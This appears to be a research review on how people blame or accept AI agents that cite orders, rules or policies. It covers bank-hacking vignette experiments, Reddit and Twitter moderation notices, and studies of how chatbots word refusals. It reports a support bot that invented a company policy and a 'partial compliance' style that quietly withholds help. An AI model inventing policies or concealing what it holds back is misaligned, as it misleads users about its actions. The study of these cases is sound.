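|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking this bank | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| Make money quickly | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
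| Only that he wanted funds | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

People blamed the AI more than the user only when the user had let it choose the means. A specific order cut the AI's blame by about a third and raised Brown's by 37 points. The two ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so participants could have blamed both heavily or neither. But the combined blame was similar with a specific order (134 points) and a broad request (124 points), so the specific order seems to have shifted blame from the AI to Brown rather than removed it.

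People blamed the AI as much for hacking a bank after Brown had made a broad request for money as they did when it had acted on its own ambitions. Each group had just over 50 people, so a difference of perhaps ten points could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of one.

Participants who read about the specific order thought the hack was about as unlikely to have happened without the AI as without Brown, so they still thought the AI's role mattered. They also thought the AI was less able to foresee the losses when it was following the order, although it broke into the same accounts either way. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under a specific order as a mechanism that passes on what the user wants, and therefore focus on the user instead.

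### What this means for "I was told to"

The bank story supports the expectation that people accept an AI agent's harmful decision more readily when it cites a specific order than when it cites a broad goal, because a broad goal leaves the agent responsible for the means it chose. A policy could resemble either one. In the housing example, a rule that says to stop payments above an income of $2,900 leaves the agent about as little choice as Brown's specific order did. A policy of "preventing overpayment" is closer to his request for money, and if an agent cites it, people may want to know who decided what counts as overpaying.

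The 26-point drop in blame may not carry over directly to such cases, for several reasons. In the story about the broad request, the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", and this wording may have added to the blame. The story about the specific order calls Brown "malicious", which may have made the AI look better by comparison. Hacking a bank is also a crime that Brown had no right to order. His instruction could excuse the AI but could hardly justify the hack, whereas a lawful policy might both excuse an AI and justify what it did.

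The comparison also lacks a version in which readers don't know what Brown said. Most people who get an unexplained decision from an AI don't know what instructions, if any, it had, and they may already assume that somebody told it what to do.

Some evidence suggests that many people place more responsibility on a human who works with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake in handling loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants rated the human member 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human. They did this even when asked to imagine being the human member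 themselves.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI as working within limits set by others, and so assume that the person beside it had the discretion. No one in these stories gave the AI an order, but people still partly excused it as if someone had. That suggests citing orders will reduce blame most where an AI appears to have acted on its own initiative, and least where people already regard it as a tool.

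### When the AI gives the order

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and Henry Brown hacked the bank. Another 160 people read that the AI had either told him to infiltrate the accounts or only told him to make money.

When the AI had only told Brown to make money, people gave him 94 points of blame and the AI 26. When it had told him to hack the bank, they gave him 87 and the AI 57. A specific order lowered the human's blame by about 7 points, compared with 26 for the AI in the original story. When the order was specific, people blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human or the AI had given it.

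This only appears to contradict the drone studies, in which the commanders' approval reduced blame more for a human pilot than for a machine. That approval could serve only as a justification, while an order to hack a particular bank works as an excuse, and people seem readier to believe that a machine couldn't have refused than that a human couldn't.

The comparison is also rather unfair to Brown. His order came from what the story calls a "rogue" AI, which he had no duty to obey, and the public's response to My Lai suggests that people are far more lenient toward a human who obeys a real superior. A fairer test would have a human give the same order to an AI and to another human. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado studied the case of one human instructing another in 2024. According to Carro and Lagnado, participants in that study generally picked the person who carried out the act as its cause, rather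 than the one who instigated it. The reverse result for an AI under a specific order therefore seems to be partly due to its being an AI.

An order from another AI may excuse an AI much less than an order from a person does. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the system in two. A language model interpreted Brown's request and gave detailed instructions to an "agentic tool", which broke into the accounts step by step. When Brown had only asked for money, people gave the tool 79 points of blame, more than the 70 they gave the language model directing it. They gave Brown only 28, compared with 50 when the story treated the AI as a single system.

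Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, with one agent assigning tasks to others. If an agent does harm and cites the agent above it, this may therefore do little to reduce the blame it receives, and could draw attention away from the people who set up the team. This conclusion extrapolates from one story about a theft. Participants may also have blamed the tool more just because it was the part that took the money.

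### Developers, companies and victims

Carro and Lagnado also tested versions of the story that included the AI's developer, a careless company. In the version with the specific order, the developer had found in testing that the system could identify ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants gave Brown 88 points of blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. The AI's score was close to its score without a developer in the story.

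In the version with the broad request, the developer had skipped proper safety tests. People blamed Brown less when the developer could share the blame, even though this time Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI again barely changed. Blame seems to have shifted from one human to the other while the AI kept its share, so an AI that pointed to its developer's failings might reduce blame for its user more than for itself.

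Earlier work had shown that people spread blame over several parties. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, from 2023, an AI turned down a job applicant or made an emergency patient wait for eight hours. Across three studies, 1,153 people rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI, its developer and the company or hospital using it deserved. In the hiring study, where the AI gave no reason, the averages were 3.3 for the AI, 3.5 for the developer and 3.9 for the company.

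Some participants read that the AI had given the applicant's lack of experience as the reason for its decision. Across the studies, this explanation made no reliable difference to how much any of the three were blamed. The AI cited a fact about the applicant, not an authority, but the result casts doubt on the idea that an AI can shift blame just by explaining itself.

The content of the explanation did affect blame. When the AI said that it had rejected the applicant because she was a woman, blame rose to 5.3 for the developer and 5.1 for the company, while blame for the AI stayed at 3.2. People apparently took the reason as information about those who had built and chosen the system. An AI that cites a policy people find unjust may likewise draw much more blame to its principal without changing how people judge the AI itself.

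In their comments on the AI, some participants mentioned its programming or the developers' part in the decision. They blamed the AI about one point less than others did and the developer half a point more. Blame shifted similarly in the bank story, but here participants raised the point themselves, and some may have first decided not to blame a machine and then found a reason. In the last study, some participants also read that the AI had learned to rank patients without explicit rules from its developers. This did little to change how much control they thought the developer had over the decision. A single line from an AI about its instructions may also do little to change what people believe about machines.

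Sparing an AI blame also doesn't guarantee that the blame goes to the organisation behind it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where someone was harmed through generative AI. The participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. About 36 percent put some fault on the AI in at least one of their two cases. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, and had to divide all the fault among the other three.

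With the AI removed, part of its share went to the user or the victim in 73 percent of these cases. If people thought a company simply answers for its AI, the whole share would have gone to the company. Some of this shift is arithmetic, because a juror who keeps the other shares in proportion has to raise them all. But in 27 percent of cases, the user or victim ended up with more than their proportional share. One juror had given the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Once the AI was removed, the victim's share rose to 25 percent and the company's fell to 30.

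The stories prompted some of this. In one, an AI deleted the business data of a man who had ignored two emails recommending backups, which made him easy to blame. Still, the experiment shows that deciding an AI is only a machine is separate from deciding that its owner is responsible. An AI that names the person who instructed it at least tells people whom to consider holding responsible. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the effect of naming that person, and if the instruction came from a user with no money, the victim could be worse off than if people had blamed the company.

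### People who act on an AI's advice

Humans can use the same excuse in reverse by saying that an AI told them to do it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, used real money to test whether people are punished less for selfish behavior when they follow an AI's advice. The AI in the study advised people but did not give them orders.

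Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points (worth £4) for themselves and keeping 60 while 40 went to a programme that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice, written by either a person or GPT-4, recommending one of the options. A separate, representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. For each decision-maker, they could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

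| Before choosing selfishly, the decision-maker had | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a human | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a human | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from an AI | 6.03 |

Selfish advice reduced a selfish decision-maker's punishment by about a fifth, from about 65p without advice to 52p. People who had ignored generous advice received a heavier punishment. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

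The evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. So the evaluators held people slightly more responsible for following an AI than for following a human. They didn't punish them more, though.

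Leib and colleagues offer several explanations for what they see as a gap between what people say and what they will pay for. Evaluators may not have thought the difference was worth their own money. Another explanation is that the responsibility question made them compare the two parties, while the punishment task let them punish only the decision-maker.

A simpler explanation is that the gap in responsibility was too small to produce a detectable difference in punishment. The relevant comparison is with selfish people who ignored generous advice. They received about 20 points more of the responsibility and 1.8 points more punishment than those who followed selfish advice. At that rate, a two-point difference in responsibility would change punishment by less than 0.2 points. The experiment was designed to detect a change of one point, and its results are compatible with either an effect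 below 0.2 points or no effect.

For an AI agent that cites its principal, the size of the reduction in punishment is probably more informative than the comparison between advisers. Evaluators knew for certain that the advice had been given and what it recommended, yet the advice reduced punishment by only a fifth. An order might reduce it more, because an order leaves less choice than advice does. It might also reduce it less, if people doubt that anyone gave the order.

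### Less blame is not more acceptance

In the bank experiments, Carro and Lagnado asked who had caused the losses and who deserved blame, but not whether the hack was any more acceptable. The results therefore don't show that people accept a harmful act more readily when someone ordered it. A customer who lost her savings could consider Brown the real culprit and still want her money back and the AI switched off.

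The punishment experiment comes closer to measuring acceptance, since not punishing someone is one form of it. Evaluators still spent more than twice as many points punishing selfish people who had followed selfish advice as they spent punishing generous people on average (4.3 points compared with 2.0). The advice made the selfish choice somewhat more excusable, but not acceptable.

People may even be less accepting of an AI that acts for someone else. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US about two games in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money. In the dictator game, the other player has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Sometimes the player making the offer let a language model decide.

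In the dictator game, participants rated the model's splits as less socially appropriate than the same splits from a human, although the most common ratings didn't change. In the ultimatum game, they rated rejecting an offer as more appropriate when it came from a model than from a person. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what they thought the general norm was, not necessarily their own opinion.

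The model acted for a person in each case, but the other players evidently didn't treat its offers as they would the person's own. However, the person had handed over the whole decision, much as Brown did when he asked for money. Players might react differently, perhaps more negatively, to an offer that came with the message "my user told me to offer you £2", since they would know that somebody had deliberately chosen the low figure.

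People also expect reasons from an AI whether or not they blame it. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 participants each. Participants blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions. An AI that says "I was told to" may address blame without giving the justification people expect.

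In the housing example, the two effects could easily be in opposite directions. A family that blames the agent less because a supervisor gave the order also has a reason to appeal, because a person could presumably reverse the decision.

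## Automated enforcement of rules that someone else wrote

People may even prefer an AI agent to a human when it cites a rule instead of a supervisor's order, because applying rules seems to suit a machine. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) tested this preference in five experiments about companies that needed someone to uphold ethical standards. The AI acted on rules set by an authority but never told anyone about them, so the experiments don't show the effect of citing a rule. The participants were also potential customers, and the AI wasn't enforcing anything against them.

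### Who should police a shoe company

In the first experiment, participants read about a company that wanted to make athletic shoes ethically. Half read that a self-learning AI called Evalu8 checked manufacturing practices where the company operated, and half read that one of the company's executives did. Both enforcers had completed ethics training, and both versions described the financial incentives to cut corners. Participants then rated how likely they were to buy the shoes, from 1 to 7.

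Three more experiments followed this pattern. In the fourth, half of the participants also read that the enforcer had a record of putting financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines.

| Experiment | Participants | Rating with AI enforcer | Rating with human enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Athletic shoes | 259 | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 2. Milk | 203 | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| 2. T-shirts | 193 | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| 3. Bank | 299 | 5.24 | 4.21 |
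| 4. Athletic shoes, no bad record | 601 with the next row | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| 4. Athletic shoes, bad record | | 3.49 | 3.19 |

Participants favored the AI each time. The difference was smallest for the shoes, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and largest for the bank, at 0.73 standard deviations. The bank's ratings combined people's willingness to use it with how appropriate they found the enforcer's actions. Favoring the AI in these stories is not very close to accepting a harmful decision, because participants did not have to weigh a loss to anyone.

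Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people prefer the AI because they don't suspect it of ulterior motives. An executive might overlook a bad factory to protect a bonus, while an AI has no use for the money. In the bank experiment, participants rated the human's ulterior motives at 4.4 out of 7 and the AI's at 3.0. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a third variable, linked this lower suspicion to the better ratings of the bank. However, participants rated the bank before the motives, so giving the bank a high rating may have inclined them to think well of its enforcer.

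The fourth experiment tested this explanation more directly. If the AI leads in willingness to buy because people suspect it less, the lead should disappear when people suspect both enforcers equally. The bad record cut willingness to buy by about 1.35 points for both, and the AI's lead hardly changed. However, participants still suspected the executive more than the AI, at 5.3 compared with 4.8, so the experiment did not create the equal suspicion needed to test the explanation.

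It did show that an AI can easily lose its advantage. Participants rated the AI's ulterior motives at 2.9 when it had no bad record and at 4.8 when it had one. They were also much less willing to buy from a company whose AI had a bad record than from one whose executive had a clean record. Evidently, people can suspect an AI of serving somebody's interests once they have a reason to.

The stories also favoured the AI. In at least three of the experiments, both groups read that the company paid its executives according to its profits, and the human enforcer was one of those executives. Comparing the AI with an outside auditor on a fixed salary would have been fairer.

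In the fifth experiment, which left out the executive, 302 Americans compared an AI with a human. They read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. About half read that the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them consistently, while the rest read that it had no such standards yet and needed someone to define them. Participants then used a slider from 0 to 100 to indicate whether Everett, a human, or Evalu8, the AI, would produce more ethical outcomes, with 100 the strongest preference for the AI.

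The average was 46.9 for applying standards and 34.5 for defining them. People were more open to an AI that applied standards than to one that defined them, but they didn't prefer the AI in either role. An average of 46.9 is too close to 50 to show a preference. The AI's earlier lead may have depended on its rival having a bonus to protect, although choosing between two enforcers is also a different task from rating a company's shoes.

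When participants explained their choices, 35 percent of those considering an AI that applies rules mentioned its lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent of those considering an AI that makes them. Thirty-three percent said that moral matters need a human when the role was applying rules, and 52 percent said so when it was making them. So even when the rules were already written, about as many people said the job needed a human as cited the AI's impartiality as an advantage.

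### Credit for following rules and credit for following orders

These results seem to conflict with the drone studies, in which going along with commanders affected blame much less for an AI than for a human pilot. An AI that applies a company's standards also does what its superiors want, yet here people liked it better than a human who did the same.

Part of the conflict comes from the studies asking different questions. Participants in the drone studies judged a decision the AI had already made. Nyilasy and colleagues deliberately didn't say how well the enforcer behaved, so their participants had to predict it. A driver may trust a breathalyser more than a police officer's sense of smell without thinking the breathalyser deserves praise. Likewise, people could expect an AI to follow a rule more faithfully than a human would, but still give it no credit for doing so.

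The difference between a rule and an order may matter too. With a rule, the main worry is that someone will bend it for a friend or a bribe, and an enforcer without motives of its own is some protection against that. An order usually concerns one case, and the worry is whether the person who gave it had a good reason. If the reason was bad, an AI that carries out the order offers no protection. This would fit with the experiments on nursing robots, in which people were less accepting of forced medication on a doctor's order when a robot gave it than when a human did. But the fifth experiment compared a rule with no rule, and nobody seems to have tested the same act under a standing rule and under an order.

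A third possibility is that the cases differ in difficulty. Checking whether a supplier uses forced labour can take a lot of work, but few people doubt what should happen if it does. In the drone story, either choice may cost innocent lives. The comments about moral matters needing a human suggest that difficulty has some effect. But in the fifth experiment, the participants whose company had no standards also faced the harder moral task, so the result can't separate the effect of having no rule from the effect of difficulty. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that applying rules can take discretion when the rules are ambiguous or conflict. In the housing example, an AI might seem a good enforcer for a family well over the income limit but a poor one for a family whose March income included years of back wages.

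These experiments probably differ most from the housing example in who the decision harms. When Evalu8 rejects a supplier, the supplier loses a contract and the shopper has a clearer conscience. Shoppers want a strict enforcer because they don't trust the company it monitors. A family that has lost its rent money may have hoped for an exception, and the AI's resistance to favours, which reassures shoppers, also makes it harder to plead with.

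An AI's apparent lack of motives could still make its decision easier to accept when it cites a policy, since people may be less likely to suspect an AI than a manager of using the policy to hide another motive. But Nyilasy and colleagues note that people might suspect employees of building their own motives into the AI. They also cite a 2024 finding by the marketing scholar Noah Castelo that people turn to algorithms more readily when they see human decision-makers as corrupt. A tenant might therefore welcome an AI that applies the rules if they think the housing office favours its friends, but would have no reason to if they think the office wrote the rules to save money.

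### Telling people why their post has gone

Social platforms provide evidence from people subject to the decisions, because they enforce written rules against millions of users and often send a notice that gives a reason. Most users never become involved in a dispute over moderation (*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, 2022), so surveys of users in general mostly measure the views of onlookers. The most relevant studies followed people who had broken a rule, or who a moderator thought had broken one.

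Much of the early work concerned Reddit, a site made up of more than a million communities called subreddits. Volunteer moderators run each one, usually with their own rules. When they remove a post, they can explain why, let an automated tool post a prepared explanation, or say nothing.

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of the removal of one of their posts. About 60 percent thought the removal was unfair and 24 percent thought it was fair. In their comments, 37 percent wrote that they didn't understand why the post was removed. People who had received an explanation rated the removal as fairer (regression coefficient 0.38) and were slightly more willing to post in the same subreddit again (0.09).

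Among the 360 people who had received an explanation, those who learned something new from it thought the removal fairer than the others did. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that some of them had broken a rule by mistake and realised it only when they read the explanation. A notice that cites a rule may therefore work best on people who didn't know the rule.

People who said they had read the rules before posting thought the removal less fair, with a coefficient of −0.31. The paper's abstract states the opposite, but its results section reports the negative figure as surprising. Some respondents complained that the rules were subjective or hard to follow, and others insisted that they had complied. People who know the rules can more easily dispute a citation of them, and perhaps feel more wronged by a bad one. People who found the rules clear thought the removal fairer, so vague rules may be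 part of the problem.

All of these findings could reflect differences between users or between subreddits. Moderators who explain removals may also make better decisions. Only 8.2 percent of the people the researchers contacted took part, and 42 percent of respondents hadn't noticed the removal until the invitation arrived. Those who hadn't noticed presumably make up much of the group without an explanation, and they were rating the fairness of a removal that a stranger had just told them about.

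Jhaver also worked with Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert to study what people did afterwards, using 32 million Reddit posts. According to the abstract, which is reproduced in the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*, offering explanations reduced the odds that moderators would remove a user's later posts. The design doesn't firmly establish that the explanations caused this difference. The researchers used regression to compare users who had and hadn't received explanations, and moderators may prefer to explain the rules to people who seem likely to listen.

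Twitter, now called X, enforced its rules more centrally. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (*Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, 2022) surveyed users who had recently broken its rules on hateful conduct, abuse, or the promotion of suicide and self-harm. Of the 10,487 who started the survey, 22 percent broke a rule again within 90 days. People who thought Twitter's process had been fair were less likely to break a rule again, but the relationship was tiny (a coefficient of −0.05). The whole model, which included each person's previous violations, explained only 3 percent of the variation in who broke the rules again.

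Two of the survey's statements, "Twitter clearly explained why my Tweet wasn't allowed" and "I understand why Twitter asked me to remove my Tweet", come close to measuring whether a citation had worked. Users who agreed with them tended to see the process as much fairer (correlations of 0.52 and 0.61) but were only slightly less likely to break the rules again (−0.06 for both). The statement most strongly related to fairness was "Twitter treated me with respect", at 0.64, although no one from the company had dealt with these users in person. Someone who already regretted a tweet could easily agree with all three statements and also be unlikely to repeat it, which would produce these correlations even if the notice had no effect.

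Some recipients also seem to pay little attention to notices. Everyone in the survey had received one within the previous 30 days, but when asked whether Twitter had any rules about appropriate behaviour, 10 percent said no and 16 percent weren't sure.

The strongest evidence that a message can change behaviour comes from an experiment on Facebook that Tyler, Katsaros and others published in 2021. They randomly chose some users whose posts Facebook had taken down to receive a message about the fairness of its enforcement procedures. These users were less likely to post violating content again than those who received no message, and the random assignment makes differences between users an unlikely explanation. Katsaros and colleagues describe the message as education about the platform's rules, sent in the week after the removal. It therefore did more than name the broken rule, so the experiment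 can't show whether naming the rule would have been enough.

People interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that platforms often don't even tell users what the problem is. One said a TikTok notice might just read "This content was removed because of a Community Guidelines violation." That is about as uninformative as "Agency rules require me to end your payment." The user can appeal, but has to guess what to argue.

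### Bots and human moderators

The two Reddit studies from 2019 found no advantage in having a human rather than a bot explain a removal. In the survey, people thought a removal about equally fair whether they believed a bot or a person had explained it. In the larger study, explanations from humans were no better than those from bots at preventing later removals. Jhaver and colleagues suggest this is because human moderators often paste in prepared text, so the two kinds of notice can look much the same. Almost a third of the people who had received an explanation couldn't say whether a bot or a person had sent it.

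In *Online Content Moderation*, Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023) reviewed later studies and argued that algorithms don't necessarily conflict with a fair procedure. In their view, platforms can automate enforcement and still give users an explanation, respectful treatment and a chance to respond.

More recent data seem to favour the bots. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million moderation messages sent to 9.3 million Reddit users from 2021 to 2025. They sorted the senders by username into bots, accounts shared by a subreddit's moderators, and personal accounts. From each user's posting record, they estimated the probability that the user had withdrawn from posting, kept breaking rules, or done neither, which they counted as compliance.

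Users who heard from a bot were more likely to comply, on average, than those who heard from a personal account (by 4.5 percentage points) or a team account (by 7.8 points). They were also less likely to withdraw, by 7.2 and 8.5 points respectively. Differences in repeated rule-breaking were too small to be meaningful, so the bots' advantage was mostly that they drove fewer people away.

Zhou and colleagues think this happens because users see a bot's notice as the neutral application of a rule, while a person's notice can feel like a personal judgment. This resembles the ulterior-motive explanation, but the researchers had only posting records and couldn't ask users what they thought of the moderator. They suggest that users who deal with a team account can't tell whether it is a person or a machine and conclude that an appeal is hopeless. If so, a notice from "the moderation team" could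 have some of the drawbacks of both human and bot notices.

Bots and humans handle different violations, which is a problem for the comparison. These are the shares of each sender's messages that concerned four common or serious problems, calculated from the study's counts.

| Reason for removal | Bots | Team accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account too new, unverified or low-scoring | 55% | 18% | 15% |
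| Wrong format or structure | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Breaking a subreddit's rules or straying off its subject | 8% | 29% | 26% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |

More than half of the bots' messages went to people whose accounts didn't yet qualify to post. A new account gets older without its owner doing anything, so some of these users would have looked compliant whoever had written to them. The mix of violations can't fully explain the bots' advantage, which held within each category and was largest for harmful or illegal content. But the categories are broad enough that cases within them can differ. A bot can catch a banned word, while human moderators are more likely to handle veiled insults, whose authors may also be more inclined to argue.

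Zhou and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause. An experiment could do so by randomly putting a bot's name or a moderator's name on identical notices. It would also need to specify the kind of bot. Many Reddit bots only match posts against patterns, and sorting accounts by whether their names contain "bot" or "auto" can't distinguish these from AI systems that interpret a rule themselves. The results are therefore better evidence about simple pattern-matching bots than about AI agents with discretion.

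Across all removals, notices that gave causes and reasons were associated with less repeated rule-breaking, while longer, more elaborate notices were associated with more. The link between length and repeated rule-breaking was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a long justification makes people feel how serious the accusation is and resist it. The link could equally arise because moderators write longer notices to people who have already caused trouble.

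Notices with more logical connecting words, a rough sign of step-by-step reasoning, were associated with less repeated rule-breaking for formatting violations but more for account problems. This may be because users can fix a title once they are told how, but can only wait if their account is too new. The researchers tested 480 combinations of wording with sender or type of violation, and only 33 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, so the individual patterns need to be replicated before anyone designs notices around them.

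Having a post removed is a fairly mild penalty, and people can usually try again. Liangfei Qiu, who co-authored a study of about 10,000 Reddit users, argues in an account from the UF Warrington College of Business that removals can teach people what a community expects. Bans, which stop people from posting, more often provoke resentment and defiance. A stopped housing payment is closer to a ban, because the family can't submit a better version of its March income. The family can act on an explanation of the rule only if the agency has made a mistake or the rule allows an exception.

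## Chatbots that cite guidelines or company policy

In April 2025, a support bot for Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere, made up a company policy in an email to a customer. Cursor had been logging people out when they switched between devices, and the customer had asked why. The AI bot, called "Sam", replied that Cursor was meant for "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

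### The login policy that nobody wrote

The customer posted about the email on Reddit, where readers took it as confirmation that the policy had changed. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) reports posts from users who were cancelling their subscriptions. About three hours later, the company replied on Reddit that it had no such policy and that people could use Cursor on several machines. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) attributes the reply to cofounder Michael Truell, who blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and apologised for the confusion.

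Ars Technica (2025) reported that the company also refunded the customer and traced the logouts to a change meant to make sessions more secure. The company now labels AI-written support emails.

In this real incident, an AI cited its company's policy to someone the policy would affect, and that seems to have made matters worse. Customers expect a company to fix a bug, but they expect it to keep a policy it has chosen. Citing a policy therefore made an accident look like a deliberate decision. The robot scout had a similar problem when it said it had chosen the dangerous route.

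This is only one incident, and it has no comparison group. Nobody counted the cancellations, and customers who weren't bothered by such an email had no reason to post about it. People were also angry about more than the policy. One commenter quoted by Ars Technica thought giving a bot a human name and no label was "clearly intended to be deceptive", so some customers may have left because they felt tricked rather than because of the policy.

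The people whose reactions Goldman quotes blamed the company. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote that an AI can't take responsibility for its mistakes, so whoever deployed it is responsible. The invented policy may have contributed to this reaction, because customers assumed that Anysphere had written it.

### How models word a refusal

Chatbots also give explanations when they refuse a request. A refusal usually harms the user much less than a stopped housing payment does, because the user can rephrase the question or ask another chatbot. Research on refusals is therefore mainly evidence about mild harms.

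Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted refusals by the reason the model gave. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, which refused 77 percent of the time. The table shows each type's share of refusals, with an invented example.

| Type | Example | Who or what seems responsible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't help with that." | Left open | 23% |
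| Capacity | "I don't have access to that information." | The model's limits | 1% |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow me to help with that." | Whoever wrote the guidelines | 6% |
| Ethics | "I won't help, because this could hurt someone." | The user, for asking | 70% |

Li and colleagues draw on Scott and Lyman's work on accounts, which distinguishes excuses from justifications. A refusal that cites guidelines works much like an excuse because it presents the limit as imposed from outside. A refusal that gives an ethical reason is a justification, and it also implies that the user asked for something wrong.

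These models therefore do not often cite a rule when they refuse a harmful request. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92 percent of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals. Apologies have also become less common, falling from more than 90 percent of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 to at most 4 percent by those from early 2026.

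A language model did the sorting, though it chose the same reason as the human coders in 72 of 77 test cases. The bigger limitation is that every request was harmful. Company support bots mostly turn down ordinary requests, such as late refunds, where policy is the obvious reason to give and an ethical one would sound absurd. Policy-based refusals are probably far more common there.

### Whether a reason makes a refusal easier to take

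Research on how users respond to these wordings is recent. Joel Wester and colleagues (2024) compared several styles of refusal in a paper whose title quotes the stock phrase "As an AI language model, I cannot". In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that users found brief denials without a justification more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than informative ones.

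Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger test with 480 people in the United States. Each participant had eight short exchanges with chatbots and took on a harmless motive in half of them and a malicious one in the other half. For example, a participant who asked how vaccines work might be a medical student or someone writing a speech against vaccination. The chatbot then answered in full or responded in one of four other ways:

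- A direct refusal was a flat "I can't answer that."
- An explained refusal added a reason.
- A redirection declined but offered information on a related, safer topic.
- Partial compliance gave general information that the user couldn't act on, without mentioning that anything was missing.

The average ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, follow from the study's regression results.

| Response | Satisfaction | Would use again | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustration |
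|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Giving a reason improved every rating. It raised transparency by about 1.5 points but satisfaction by only about 0.8, which left satisfaction well below the midpoint. Participants seem to have understood the refusal better without liking it much more. Partial help raised satisfaction a good deal more than a reason did, which fits the earlier finding that people care more about compensation from a robot than about its explanation.

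Participants also rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, though it is the only one of the four that hides what the chatbot is doing. Presumably many of them didn't notice that the chatbot was holding back, because they rated partial compliance as only 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.2 points for a direct refusal. Part of its advantage is therefore that people didn't experience it as a refusal, so it is weak evidence about how to make them accept one.

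The requests may also have made the explanations look weak. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that sound innocent, such as one about the benefits of a balanced diet. Someone who is told that answering such a question could enable harm may find the reason silly. An explanation might be more convincing when the danger is obvious.

Nahar and colleagues tested a different kind of reason for refusing to answer. They had 599 people in the United States rate an AI's replies to 18 factual questions. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some participants saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also read that the AI hadn't found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

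With two refusals, the reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. With four refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was too small a change to be statistically reliable. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with explained or unexplained refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

This result is relevant to Bies and Shapiro's untested warning about making too many excuses, because a stock excuse stopped helping after only a few uses. The participants who saw four refusals read each reason twice in the same words, so they may have tired of the repetition or concluded that the AI wasn't much good. Customers might react in the same ways to a support bot that cites company policy several times in one conversation. One Cursor customer, who told Goldman that support had sent the same canned response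 several times about a separate problem, stopped using the product.

### What a rule-based reason might add

Neither experiment included a refusal that cites a rule. The sample explanation in Zheng and colleagues' instructions cites possible harm, so it is an ethics-based refusal, and the reasons in the other experiment concern the AI's capacity. The experiments show that giving a reason can help compared with giving none, but not whether "my guidelines don't allow it" would help as much.

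Citing a rule gives users less information than citing harm or missing evidence, so it should improve transparency less. But it doesn't imply that the user did anything wrong, and users may prefer that to a moral judgment.

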